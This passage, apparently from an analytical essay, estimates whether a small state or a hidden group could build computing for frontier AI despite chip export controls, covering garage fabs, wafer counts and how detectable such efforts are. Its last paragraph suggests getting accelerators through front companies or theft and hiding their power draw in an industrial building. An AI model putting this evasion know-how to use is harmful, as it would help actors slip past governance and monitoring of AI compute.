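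Keeping EUV scanners away from a small state with its own robots and fab would make its computing more expensive but not impossible, though training frontier AI would take more than raw computing speed. Other governments could easily see both the fab and the data centre. They could also put pressure on a small state more easily than on a rich one, unless the small state had a powerful ally.

By contrast, satellites wouldn't notice a hidden group making chips in a garage like Zeloof's, or in a warehouse containing a line of Minimal Fab cabinets. The group could make motor controllers for its robots this way, which might allow a small factory to copy itself without importing chips for its simplest machines.

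A group couldn't make useful AI chips in secret. Matching one current accelerator would take about 2 million chips with 1-micrometre features. If each chip had an area of 300 square millimetres, it would be too big for a half-inch wafer, so the group would have to divide the same circuits among smaller chips. That would take about 5.8 million wafers even if every chip worked, and a single laser writer would need around 460 years to expose them.

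The group could try to grow in a remote place until it was large enough to support a better fab. On the figures above, its economy would by then use gigawatts of power, and the heat alone would make it hard to miss. It would do much better to buy accelerators through a front company or steal them. A hundred accelerators use about 100 kilowatts, which is easy to hide in an ordinary industrial building.
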